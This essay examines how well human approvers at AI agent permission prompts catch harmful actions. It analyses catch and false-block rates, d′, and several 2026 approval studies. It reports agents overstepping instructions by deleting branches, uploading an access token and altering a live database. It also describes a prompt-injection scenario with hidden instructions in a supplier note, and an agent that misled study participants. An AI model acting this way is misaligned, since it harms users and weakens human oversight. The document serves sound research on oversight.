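# Validity threats in human-in-the-loop evaluations of AI agent safety

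## What a study of human approval measures

In a human-in-the-loop evaluation of an AI agent, researchers study the person who supervises the agent. Many agents stop before a risky step and ask someone to allow or deny it, so safety depends partly on how often that person denies harmful steps. Researchers estimate this by showing study participants harmful steps and counting the denials. The participants differ from real users in what they can lose, what they earn, what they know about the study and how long they work, and any of these differences could distort the estimate. Such a difference is a *validity threat*, a feature of a study that could make its result wrong for the people and settings the researchers want to describe.

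### Agents and permission prompts

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that combines a large language model with other software to call and execute external tools. The tool may be a web browser, a command line, an email account or a payment service. A language model on its own produces text, such as instructions for emptying an inbox, while an agent with access to the email account can empty the inbox itself.

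A *permission prompt* is the message in which an agent asks for approval before it carries out an action, and the *approver* is the person who answers. A typical prompt in Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, gives a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command, the question "Do you want to proceed?" and a list of answers. The approver can allow the command once, allow it and all similar commands from then on, hand future decisions to an automatic reviewer, or refuse. Of the five commercial agents that Michael and Roesner examined in May and June 2026, four asked the user to approve actions at least some of the time. The fifth, ChatGPT's agent mode, worked in a remote browser and gave users no chance to approve or deny actions. Recent versions of Claude Code also start interactive sessions by default in a mode where, according to Anthropic, a second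 model reviews actions in the user's place.

The actions an approver should stop are often mundane. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents from the company's internal log: one agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to a shared computing cluster, and another tried to alter the structure of a live database. The article distinguishes four reasons an agent may take such actions. It may understand the goal but overstep it, misjudge what an action will affect, follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or file (*prompt injection*), or pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic says it does not currently see in practice. The approver sees the same kind of prompt in all four cases.

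### How an approval study runs

Researchers recruit participants, give them a role and a task, and show them a series of permission prompts. Some prompts contain a *planted action*, a harmful or unauthorised action that the researchers included as a test. Participants allow or deny each request, and the software records their answers.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers each decide on 12 proposals, six legitimate and six malicious, after two practice rounds. Sessions lasted about 20 minutes. In one scenario of the kind they used, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the harm lies entirely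 in the file's contents.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a design that hides one test in each working session instead of making every second prompt a test. Paid testers did coding work in a test environment, and partway through each session the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it ran nothing dangerous. Both designs record a prompt, the researchers' label for it, and a decision.

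### Catch rate, false-block rate and approval rate

Three percentages summarise such records.

- The *catch rate* is the share of harmful actions shown to approvers that they deny.
- The *false-block rate* is the share of legitimate actions shown to approvers that they deny.
- The *approval rate* is the share of all permission prompts, harmful or not, that approvers allow.

The catch rate is the figure that most directly concerns safety, but it can be badly misleading on its own. An approver who flips a coin at every prompt has a catch rate of 50%, even though the denials are unrelated to whether an action is dangerous. Half of the legitimate work is also blocked and has to be requested again, and after enough flips the harmful actions get through too. An approver who denies everything has a catch rate of 100%, but the agent can do nothing. Hossain and colleagues report legitimate approvals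 alongside unsafe ones for this reason.

The approval rate also misleads because it depends heavily on *prevalence*, the share of permission prompts that are harmful. Suppose an approver blocks 59.6% of harmful actions and 5.9% of legitimate ones. In a study where 7 of 18 prompts are harmful, this person approves about 73% of prompts. In a workplace where one prompt in 100 is harmful, the same person, blocking at the same rates, approves about 94%. Of 1,000 prompts in that workplace, 10 would be harmful, and the approver would block about six of them, along with about 58 legitimate actions. So an approval rate from real use, such as the 97% that Anthropic reports for Claude Code, does not by itself show what share of harmful actions people catch.

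### Separating discrimination from suspicion

The remedy for a misleading catch rate comes from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology and engineering that studies how well people or machines tell a signal from background noise. *Keeping an Eye on AI (2026)*, a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task. For permission prompts, the signal is a harmful action and the noise is all the legitimate actions.

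The theory assumes that each prompt gives the approver some impression of danger. The impressions from legitimate actions follow a bell curve, and those from harmful actions follow a second bell curve of the same width, shifted towards danger. The approver denies any action whose impression falls above a threshold. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), as the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. When the curves coincide, d′ is zero and the approver cannot tell harmful actions from legitimate ones.

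Nobody can observe the impressions, but the two rates are enough to recover the distance. Let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Put the centre of the legitimate curve at 0, the centre of the harmful curve at d′, and the threshold at k. The false-block rate is the part of the legitimate curve above k, which means that z(false-block rate) = −k. The catch rate is the part of the harmful curve above k, which means that z(catch rate) = d′ − k. Subtracting the first from the second removes the threshold:

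d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-block rate)

The coin-flipper has 50% on both sides, and 0 − 0 gives a d′ of zero, as it should.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants who reviewed every action one by one blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task. They allowed 94.1% of the required actions, which gives a false-block rate of 5.9%. Since z(59.6%) is 0.24 and z(5.9%) is −1.56, d′ is 0.24 + 1.56, or about 1.8. The participants could tell the two kinds of action apart fairly well, but they leaned towards allowing. With the same d′ and a threshold midway between the curves, they would have blocked about 82% of the overreach and about 18% of the required actions.

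The d′ of 1.8 is approximate because it is calculated from group averages, and z is not linear. If one approver catches 95% of harmful actions and another 25%, and both block 6% of legitimate ones, their d′ values are 3.2 and 0.9, which average about 2.0, but calculating d′ from their average catch rate of 60% gives 1.8. Calculating d′ for each person fails when someone blocks none of 11 legitimate actions, because their rate is zero and z(0) is minus infinity. A common correction, used in *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials. With 11 trials, a rate of 0 becomes 4.5%. This is workable, but with so few trials the result depends a good deal on the correction.

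The same formula applies to Hossain and colleagues' figures. They tried several ways of presenting a request. Their conventional prompt gave a short description of the action. Their most elaborate interface also showed the user's original restriction and stated the combined effect that the pending action and the earlier steps would have.

| Approvers | Catch rate | False-block rate | d′ (approximate) |
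|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flipper | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 |
| Hossain and colleagues, most elaborate interface | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.8 |
| Yan, approval of every action | 59.6% | 5.9% | 1.8 |

The coin-flipper has a higher catch rate than the people who saw the conventional prompt. The last two rows have nearly the same d′, but their catch rates differ by 16 points. Because the tasks were different, this doesn't establish that the two groups were equally skilled, but it does show how much a catch rate can change with the threshold. The threshold also accounts for part of the gain between the two interfaces. If the people with the conventional prompt had only become more suspicious, until their false-block rate reached 14.2%, they would have caught about 57% of the malicious requests. The rest of the increase, from 57% to 75.8%, reflects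 better discrimination.

*Beyond Accuracy (2026)* warns that an accuracy score cannot distinguish these two kinds of change. When half the prompts are harmful, an approver with a catch rate of 60% and a false-block rate of 10% is right 75% of the time, and so is one with rates of 90% and 40%. The two have the same d′ and differ only in their threshold. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) ties the threshold to the value the decision-maker places on each outcome. In a study where the consequences are artificial, a participant who loses nothing by missing a danger or blocking a task may settle on a threshold that no real user would choose, while telling harmful prompts from harmless ones just as well.

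Computing d′ requires both the catch rate and the false-block rate for the same people. Anthropic reports a catch rate for its testers but no false-block rate, so it is unclear how much of that figure reflects the testers' discrimination and how much reflects their threshold for blocking.

### Ways for the number to be wrong

*External validity* is the extent to which a result holds for other people, settings, tasks and times. A catch rate is externally valid if approvers who use the product for their own work would stop about the same share of harmful actions. Yan acknowledges that the study, which used online participants and one scripted day with no real consequences, may be weak evidence about long-term use, experienced users or decisions about a person's own data and money.

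Making a study look like the real product improves external validity only where the details change what approvers do, for instance when the real prompt leaves out information that the study version supplies. Even if researchers copy a product's prompt down to the wording of the buttons, participants will still know that the bank account in the scenario belongs to nobody. A crude mock-up that puts participants' own money at stake could predict real behaviour better than a perfect replica that doesn't.

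*Sampling error* is the variation that comes from studying a limited number of people, and unlike the other problems it shrinks as that number grows. Hossain and colleagues had 20 participants for each interface. They estimated that the most elaborate interface reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with a chronological log of the same facts, with a 95% interval running from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Recruiting more volunteers through social media would narrow that interval, but the participants would still not be professional reviewers. Anthropic's study had 1,053 testers, enough to reduce the sampling error of its catch rate to about two points either way, but a sample that large still doesn't show whether paid testers behave like developers on their own projects.

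*Construct validity* concerns whether a number measures what it is supposed to measure. A catch rate is supposed to show how often people stop actions they should stop, so a "miss" has to be an action the person should have stopped. That is usually easy to judge for a command that wipes a disk, but harder for a phone call to an airport.

In Yan's simulated day, an assistant tidies the user's inbox and calendar, gets the user to the airport and finishes the trip plans. In one prompt, the assistant proposes calling the airport to confirm the flight. The assigned task did not include this call, so Yan classes it as overreach and counts an approval as a failure to block. Of the 34 people who decided on every action, 30 approved the call.

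Those approvals are arguably errors. Yan separates *task authorisation* (whether the assigned task required an action) from *personal preference* (whether the participant would want the assistant to take that kind of action). Task authorisation gives one standard for all participants, regardless of what they choose. Overstepping is also a real fault in agents, as Anthropic's incident log shows, and an approver who accepts every plausible extra action is a poor check on it.

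The objection is that the approver has the power to extend the task. A traveller who reads the proposal, thinks it sensible and says yes has authorised the call. The result is a phone call, and on this view the 30 approvals are 30 reasonable decisions. For the airport call, the objection seems the stronger argument. It is much weaker for another action on Yan's list, permanently deleting an old work timesheet, which 12 of the 34 approved and nobody could undo.

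The results depend on how one debatable action among seven, the airport call, is labelled. Leaving it out of the harmful set raises the catch rate from 59.6% to about 68% and d′ from about 1.8 to about 2.0. Moving it to the legitimate set gives nearly the same figures.

Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by writing the restriction into the task, as in the auditor scenario, where sending raw rows plainly contradicts "summary totals only". The approver must also be able to see the contradiction. The conventional prompt used by Hossain and colleagues showed neither the restriction nor the earlier steps, so a miss there may be due more to the prompt than to the person reading it. Researchers can also ask participants about the actions afterwards. Yan's sessions ended with a list of the actions that had run, and participants marked each as fine, unwanted or uncertain. If a participant approved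 an action and later marked it as unwanted, the approval was an error by the participant's own standard rather than one imposed by the researcher.

Even with sound labels and a large enough sample, the measured catch rate can still differ from the real one. The real rate depends on the approvers, the agent and the kinds of harm they face, so a comparison has to hold those fixed. If the measured rate is too high, people will rely on approvers who let more harm through than the study suggested. If it is too low, a developer may replace human approval with something worse. An assessment of each threat should therefore estimate how far it pushes the measured rate above or below the real one. A threat can move the rate by changing how well participants tell harmful actions from safe ones or how readily they deny actions in general, and the false-block rate helps to distinguish these two effects.

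## Recent approval studies and why their results differ

Three 2026 studies measured how often people deny harmful actions at a permission prompt. Their catch rates ranged from 13.6% to 75.8%, a spread far too wide for sampling error to explain. Two other 2026 studies measured related abilities, such as spotting faults in an agent's finished code. The five research teams recruited different people, gave them different tasks and planted different kinds of harm, and any of these choices could have affected the results.

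### A dangerous command in a coding session

The largest study had the lowest catch rate. Anthropic hired its testers through a research vendor and showed each of them one dangerous command partway through a coding session, so the result is based on one decision from each of 1,053 people. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured.

The testers denied 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic compared their decisions with those of auto mode, the Claude Code setting in which a classifier model, rather than the user, decides whether to allow or block each proposed action. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. It allowed six that testers had denied.

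| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester denied | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped only slightly, from 89.0% to 89.6% (943 commands). If the testers' denials had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have denied about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that it allowed. They denied six, which suggests that the commands that got past the classifier also tended to get past people. People might read commands more carefully if they saw only those the classifier had allowed, but the study did not test this.

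The usual 95% sampling interval for a share p of n independent decisions is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.136 and n = 1,053, the interval runs from roughly 11.5% to 15.7%. It describes how much the result would vary if Anthropic repeated the study with new testers from the same vendor, in the same environment and with the same instructions. The testers would still have no project of their own to lose and would still know they were being evaluated. If those conditions lower the catch rate by 20 points, they do so in every repeat, and the interval is centered on the wrong value.

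The margin may be too small even as a measure of sampling error. Anthropic does not list the commands or say how many different ones it used. If the 1,053 testers saw only ten different commands between them, a different ten might have given a noticeably different result.

The testers' d′ could vary widely because their false-block rate is unreported. It would be about 0.5, which is poor, if they denied 5% of harmless commands, and about 1.2 if they denied 1%. To match the 1.8 of Yan's participants, they would have had to deny only about one harmless command in 500, and people absorbed in their coding may well have denied that few. Anthropic also gives no false-block rate alongside the classifier's 89%.

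Anthropic published these figures on 7 August 2026, in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default a week later for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In an earlier engineering article, Anthropic had described "approval fatigue", the loss of attention that comes with repeated approvals, as a problem auto mode was meant to solve. A low human catch rate therefore helped the company's case for a product change. Anthropic does not appear to have published a fuller methods report. The August article omits the testers' pay and any rules for excluding sessions, and it is vague about who the testers were. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in the text but "paid developers" in a chart caption.

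The choice of commands may have favoured the classifier. Anthropic designed it to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and "clearly dangerous" commands presumably fall mostly into those groups. For another test in the same article, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, withheld a set of attacks from Anthropic so that nobody could tune the classifier to them. Anthropic mentions no such precaution for the tester study.

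Despite these doubts, the classifier probably does catch more of these commands than real users would. Pay, boredom and the knowledge of being tested affect people but not the classifier, so these biases don't cancel out in the comparison as they would if they affected both equally. But to match the classifier, real users would have to catch more than six times the share of these commands that the testers caught. Even with the best interface that Hossain and colleagues tried, and with half of all requests malicious, participants caught only 75.8% of the malicious ones.

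The 13.6% figure itself is much less reliable as an estimate for developers working on their own projects. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves, rather than rely on the classifier, for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems an organisation runs on.

### A simulated day with an assistant

Yan collected data in the same week and found a catch rate more than four times as high. The 113 participants, recruited through the testing platform UserTesting, were US residents who did not work in the software industry. Each received $10 for a session averaging about 11 minutes. They supervised a scripted assistant through 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven went beyond the tasks, for example by buying a lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. The instructions compared the job to "supervising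 a new assistant", and participants had no other work to do.

The 34 people who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach. They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 prompts, or about 8 seconds per decision. Hossain and colleagues' participants took longer, a median of 16.3 seconds over a conventional prompt, but caught only 45.0%. This doesn't show that quick decisions are harmless, because the two sets of prompts required different judgements. Noticing that nobody requested a lounge pass takes less thought than working out what an attached file contains.

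Two other groups went through the same simulated day with different approval arrangements. In one group of 44 people, a model had selected in advance which actions to let through. It let eight through and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants denied those seven 53.9% of the time. In the other group, 35 people first set standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Most chose "ask". When an action that went beyond the task then led to a permission prompt, they denied it only 33% of the time.

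All three groups read the same description of each action, but the share of overreach prompts they denied ranged from 33% to 60%. Part of that gap reflects differences in who saw which prompts. In the rules group, a participant who had chosen "never" for private data got no prompt about private messages, so the group's prompts went disproportionately to people who had left the question open. Including automatic blocks, the rules group stopped 39.6% of the overreach, still well below the 59.6% stopped by the group asked to approve every action.

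Yan first assigned participants to the three groups at random, then recruited more people for only the rules group because it was smaller than the others. After exclusions, 16 of its 35 members came from the randomised batch and 19 from the top-up, so the comparison between that group and the others is only partly randomised. When Yan repeated the analysis without the top-up, the rules group still blocked less than the group that reviewed every action, by 25 percentage points instead of 20. The top-up does not affect the 59.6% figure, because all 34 people behind it joined in the first batch.

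A questionnaire given before the simulated day may also have raised the catch rate. Every participant answered eight questions about what an assistant should do automatically, ask about first or never do. Five of the questions described an assistant doing something unrequested: buying an optional pass, posting a public update, deleting an old record, looking through financial accounts and reading private messages. All of the seven planted actions except the call to the airport closely match one of those descriptions.

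Participants blocked each of the six actions with a matching question 65% to 79% of the time, and the airport call, which had no matching question, 12% of the time. They may have been more willing to refuse something they had just considered in the abstract. The call was also the cheapest and most plausibly helpful of the seven actions, so the data cannot separate the two explanations. Real users of an assistant do not answer a questionnaire about overreach before they start work, so if the questions did make participants more likely to block actions, 59.6% is too high an estimate for real users.

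Outsiders can inspect more of Yan's study than of Anthropic's tester study. Yan fixed the outcomes and exclusion rules in advance, printed the approval count for every overreach action and released the participants' records without names. A reader can therefore remove the airport call and recalculate the catch rate, while nobody outside Anthropic can do the same for a doubtful command in its study.

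### Checking finished code

An agent's user may have to judge both the work it produces and the actions it takes. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, treats these as separate tasks. Studies of code review have mostly not covered permission prompts, and studies of permission prompts have mostly been done outside software development, so there is little evidence on whether developers who read code carefully also read permission prompts carefully.

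In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people check finished code. They gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each and controlled what the coding agent produced. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it visibly failed the automatic checks, and in two it contained a *silent defect*, an error the checks did not detect. For instance, the code in a billing task ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers had warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

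Participants found and repaired 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a supervisor's confidence is weak evidence that the work is sound.

Inattention explains only some of the misses. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory tests. In 40 cases they investigated a risk related to the task's requirements, and in 35 of those their checks produced evidence of the defect. They recognised it in 30 cases and repaired it in 26. Two more repairs came by other routes. In the billing task, rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the defect. To find it, a participant had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund, then notice that the total was not zero. Some approvers who miss a problem at a permission prompt may likewise have read the prompt and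 failed to see what was wrong.

The 39% should not be averaged with the catch rates from approval studies. A person reviewing code has minutes to work and can test a suspicion. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. A person at a permission prompt has a few lines of text and must answer before anything happens. That person succeeds by denying a bad command, whereas the programmers had to repair the fault, and in four cases they recognised it but failed to fix it. A later reviewer may also catch bad code, while an approved deletion takes effect at once.

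The study also shows unusually clearly how much results depend on the faults that researchers choose. Participants resolved 75% of the billing defects but only 8% of those in a timetable task, where the code merged back-to-back classes that should have stayed separate. Counting the 71 attempts as independent gives a 95% margin of about 11 points either way. But if the six defects are meant to represent all the silent defects an agent might introduce, the relevant sample size is six. The six success rates have a standard deviation of about 23 points. Dividing by √6 and multiplying by 2.57, the factor for a sample this small, gives a margin of about 24 points, or an interval from roughly 15% to 64%.

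In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people everyday and professional tasks to complete with an agent that misled them. Under the basic conditions, only 8.6% said afterwards that they had noticed anything unusual. This figure measures what people noticed, not what they refused.

### Five designs side by side

| | Anthropic | Yan, approval of every action | Hossain and colleagues | Dissanayake and colleagues | Li and colleagues, basic conditions |
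|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Denied 13.6% of dangerous commands | Denied 59.6% of overreach | Denied 45.0% to 75.8% of malicious requests, depending on the interface | Repaired 39% of silent defects | 8.6% noticed something unusual |
| Prevalence | One prompt per session, sometimes after 50 or more others | 7 of 18 prompts | 6 of 12 prompts | 2 of 6 tasks, plus 2 with visible failures | All 3 tasks |
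| Was supervision the main task? | No, coding was | Yes | Yes | Partly; participants built features with the agent and checked them | No, the assigned job was |
| Visibility of the harm | A clearly dangerous command in the prompt | A plain description, to compare with the assigned tasks | From a short description to a statement of the combined effect | Hidden in code that passed the checks | Varied between tasks |
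| Participants | 1,053 paid testers | 34 US residents from outside the software industry | 80 volunteers from social media, 20 per interface | 36 programmers with at least basic Python | 303 people from the recruitment site Prolific |
| Pay | Amount not published | $10 for about 11 minutes | None | Amount not published | €9 an hour |
| What participants knew | That they were under evaluation, but not on what | That they were supervising an assistant and that no answer was right or wrong | That they were reviewing an agent's requests | That the checks were basic; after three tasks, how they had done | How to use the platform, but not that the study concerned security |

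Anthropic's and Yan's catch rates differ by 46 percentage points. The two studies also differ in how common the harmful prompts were, what kind of harm they involved, who the participants were, whether they had other work and what they knew about the study. Two results aren't enough to show how much each of these five differences contributed. Adding the other studies doesn't solve this, because they used different tasks and counted success differently. The factors may also interact. For example, the rarity of harmful prompts might have little effect on participants who are only looking for them, but a large effect on participants who are also fixing a bug.

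The prevalence of harmful actions and the participants' main task are the most natural candidates for explaining the differences. Of the three studies of permission prompts, the two with high prevalence had higher catch rates than the one where harm was rare. But those two also made supervision the participants' only job, so the results fit either explanation equally well. Yan's second group provides a small check on the effect of prevalence. Because the model had already let eight legitimate actions through, seven of the ten prompts this group saw were overreach, compared with seven of 18 for the group that decided on every action. The second group denied slightly less of the overreach, 53.9% against 59.6%. Raising prevalence from 39% to 70% evidently did not make people stricter, but both levels are so high that the comparison is weak evidence about harm that appears once in a hundred prompts.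 Hossain and colleagues warn that professional reviewers who rarely see a violation may behave differently from the participants in their study.

The visibility of the harm cannot by itself explain the ranking, because Anthropic's testers caught the least even though the danger in front of them was the most obvious. Visibility still matters, other things being equal. In Hossain and colleagues' study, adding the exact details of the request to a conventional prompt raised the catch rate from 45.0% to 56.7%. Adding the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps raised it to 67.5%, and organising that information around its consequences raised it to 75.8%, although this last gain could be due to chance. The information on the screen may therefore raise the catch rate by about 30 percentage points, so something in Anthropic's study must have outweighed that effect.

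Most testers may not have read the command. Suppose they read one prompt in five and recognised 68% of the dangerous commands they read, about the rate at which Yan's participants blocked overreach other than the airport call. They would then catch 0.2 × 68%, or 13.6%, which is the figure Anthropic reports. Testers who read every prompt but judged most of the commands acceptable could produce the same result. The difference matters for choosing a remedy, because a clearer prompt helps only people who look at it. Decision times or eye tracking could help distinguish the two cases, but Anthropic's article includes neither.

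Differences in pay do not match the differences in results either. Hossain and colleagues' unpaid volunteers caught a larger share with every interface than Anthropic's paid testers did. Yan's flat fee works out at about $55 an hour, far above the €9 that Li and colleagues offered, but the two studies' tasks were too different for a useful comparison.

The choice of planted actions alone could produce much of the spread. In Yan's study, the same 34 people blocked 12% of the airport calls and 79% of the public posts. Treating the seven actions as a sample of all possible overreach, as with the six coding defects, gives a margin of about 20 points around the 59.6%. If Anthropic had planted airport calls, or Yan had planted commands that wipe a disk, the two results might have been much closer together or even further apart.

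Separating these causes would take an experiment that changes one feature at a time. Researchers could recruit everyone from one source, use one set of planted commands and randomly assign people to four groups. The groups would differ in whether harmful prompts were rare or common and whether supervision was the only job or interrupted coding. If each person were judged on a single planted command and one group's catch rate were 13.6%, the study would need about 235 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point rise in another group. The total, about 940 people, is fewer than Anthropic hired.

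## Low personal stakes and payment for taking part

None of the people in the three permission-prompt studies owned the data, money or code that a planted action threatened. An approver's *stakes* are what that person loses if a harmful action goes through, or if a denial holds up legitimate work. *Pay* is what researchers give people for taking part, and it may or may not depend on their decisions. The two are easy to confuse because both can be measured in dollars. Yan's participants each received $10 whatever the assistant did, so they had no stakes. A hobbyist who runs an agent on a home computer does have stakes, even though nobody pays them to do it.

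### The argument from low stakes

The argument that low stakes distort approval studies has three premises:

1. Participants lose nothing by approving a harmful action.
2. People check more when they can lose more.
3. More checking catches more harmful actions.

If all three premises are true, studies understate real users' catch rate. A company that replaced human approval because the measured rate was low could then be removing a safeguard that works better than measured. Each premise is true only in some circumstances, and a short cost calculation helps show which.

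### When reading a prompt is worth the time

Suppose an approver can answer a prompt at a glance or read it first. Let p be the chance, as the approver sees it, that the action is harmful, L the approver's loss if a harmful action goes through, and c the cost of reading, which is mostly time. The approver would deny a harmful action with probability h₀ after a glance and h₁ after reading. The expected cost of glancing is p(1 − h₀)L, and the expected cost of reading is p(1 − h₁)L + c. Reading is cheaper when p(h₁ − h₀)L is greater than c. With g for the gain in detection, h₁ − h₀, the rule is:

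p·g·L > c

The figures in this table are invented to show how the rule works. Reading takes 30 seconds in each case, and an hour is worth $100 to the developer and $20 to the testers.

| Approver | p | g | L | p·g·L | c | Worth reading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer on a personal project | 1/1,000 | 0.5 | $5,000 | $2.50 | $0.83 | Yes |
| Tester on a flat fee | 1/30 | 0.5 | $0 | $0 | $0.17 | No |
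| Tester with a $20 bonus per catch | 1/30 | 0.5 | $20 | $0.33 | $0.17 | Yes |

The bonus replaces L in the last row because a tester who misses a harmful action forfeits it. It makes reading worthwhile only because harmful prompts are common in this imaginary study. If they were as rare as they are for the developer, a bonus of $20 per catch would average one cent per prompt, and it would have to exceed $333 to make reading worthwhile.

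People with nothing to lose sometimes read the prompts, although the rule, taken literally, predicts that they never do. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers had no stakes and no pay, but they spent a median of 16 seconds on a conventional prompt and caught 45% of the malicious requests. Camerer and Hogarth (1999) point out in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* that people come to experiments with goals besides money, such as doing well or pleasing the experimenter, and that volunteers are probably more motivated than most. Some of these goals discourage checking. For example, a participant may want to look clever by deciding quickly.

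Suppose a volunteer's time is worth $20 an hour, so 16 seconds cost about 9 cents. When half the prompts are harmful and g is 0.5, reading is worthwhile for anyone who values a catch at more than about 36 cents. When one prompt in 50 is harmful, that threshold rises to about $9. Pride in doing well might therefore keep a volunteer reading through 12 prompts but not through a long coding session. Hardly anyone does this arithmetic at a prompt, though, and people who get used to skimming can keep doing it even after reading becomes worthwhile.

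### Losses outside the laboratory

Participants lose almost nothing by approving an unsafe action, but this matters less than it seems to because many real approvers also lose little. For example, when an engineer lets an agent upload an access token to a shared computing cluster, an attacker may never find the token. If one does, the damage may appear months later, and the employer will pay for most of it.

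Suppose a harmful action would cost a company $50,000, and the employee who approves it expects to bear 2% of that in extra work and embarrassment, so the employee's L is $1,000. With the developer's other figures from the table, reading is worth 50 cents to the employee and costs 83 cents, so the employee skims. The same reading is worth $25 to the company. A person whose agent can spend from a personal bank account bears most of any loss, so a study with no stakes is a poorer model of that person than of the employee.

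In real work, denying an action also has consequences for the developer. The agent stops, and the developer has to explain the refusal, find another way to do the job or do it by hand, perhaps close to a deadline. Yan's participants had no work of their own that a denial could delay. Shielding people from the consequences of a harmful action makes them readier to approve, but shielding them from delays makes them readier to deny. An approval study usually does some of both, so low stakes could in principle raise or lower the measured catch rate.

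### Borrowed accounts and real ones

Experiments on online banking have compared people who risk a real loss with people who only imagine one. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues recruited 67 customers of one bank from on and around the Harvard campus. Almost all were students, and each received $25 for completing five small tasks, such as looking up the date of their last statement.

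The researchers assigned people to three groups in rotation. One group of 19 played a doctor running banking errands on a Sunday and used a test account. Another 20 played the same doctor, but their instructions included an extra paragraph about wanting to keep the password out of the wrong hands. The remaining 28 logged in to their own accounts.

The last three tasks showed increasingly obvious signs that the bank's website might be a forgery. First, the browser's padlock and the "https" in the address disappeared. Next, a maintenance notice replaced the picture each customer had chosen to identify the genuine site. Finally, a full-page browser warning recommended closing the website. The connection to the bank was secure throughout, and software on the laptop recorded whether people sent their passwords, but not the passwords themselves.

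| People who entered the password despite the sign | Role-players | Role-players told to value security | Own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padlock missing | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 27 of 27 |
| Picture missing | 18 of 18 | 17 of 17 | 23 of 25 |
| Full-page warning | 10 of 18 (56%) | 12 of 17 (71%) | 8 of 22 (36%) |

Schechter and colleagues conclude that role-playing made people behave significantly less securely. They scored participants by how many warning signs they ignored before first refusing to log in, and the two role-playing groups together scored worse than the people using their own accounts (p = 0.037). If the groups did not really differ, a gap at least that large would turn up about 4% of the time. The cleanest comparison, between ordinary role-players and people using their own accounts, gave a weaker result (p = 0.184). The significant result therefore depends on the role-players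 who had read the extra paragraph about security, who were, surprisingly, the least careful group. That may be chance, but the researchers also suggest that the longer script may have strengthened the role-play.

At the full-page warning, 64% of people using their own accounts refused to continue, compared with 37% of all role-players. The difference is 26 percentage points (95% interval roughly 1 to 52). Compared with ordinary role-players alone, the difference is 19 points (interval about −11 to 50).

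A few cases could shift these figures. Three people using their own accounts said they had entered their passwords at the warning, but the software recorded nothing, and the researchers excluded them. Counting all three as refusals would widen the 26-point gap to 31 points, and counting them as entries would narrow it to 19. Some role-players forgot their instructions and logged in to their own accounts, but the researchers kept them in the role-playing group, which probably made the gap look smaller. Three other recruits refused to sign the consent form because they worried about their banking data, so the study lost some of its most cautious recruits before it began.

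Even participants who used their own accounts faced somewhat less risk than they would have at home. They sat in a university classroom, had a promise that nobody would record sensitive information, and may have felt obliged to finish the task because they were paid $25. On the other hand, Schechter and colleagues note that a customer at home with a bill due has a stronger reason to log in than someone looking up a statement date for a study.

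Having a real account at risk made almost no difference when the sign was easy to miss. Everyone using their own account entered the password when the padlock was missing, and 23 of 25 did so when the picture was missing. Only the full-page warning clearly separated the groups, and because all participants saw the signs in the same order, growing suspicion may explain part of that change. Permission prompts, like the full-page warning, interrupt the user and require an answer. But the harm inside a prompt can be as easy to overlook as the missing picture, as with the raw invoice rows in the file for the auditor. Higher stakes would probably do little to help an approver who doesn't notice the harm.

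The bank study allows a rough guess at how much low stakes might have lowered Anthropic's 13.6% catch rate. Adding the study's 26-point gap gives about 40%. Working with odds is often more sensible for low percentages. The odds of refusing were about three times as high for people using their own accounts (14 to 8) as for role-players (13 to 22), and tripling the odds for Anthropic's testers gives about 32%. Neither figure deserves much confidence, because students at a bank's login page two decades ago are weak evidence about developers supervising agents. But even a gain of 52 points, the top of the interval, would leave the testers at about 66%, well below the classifier's 89%.

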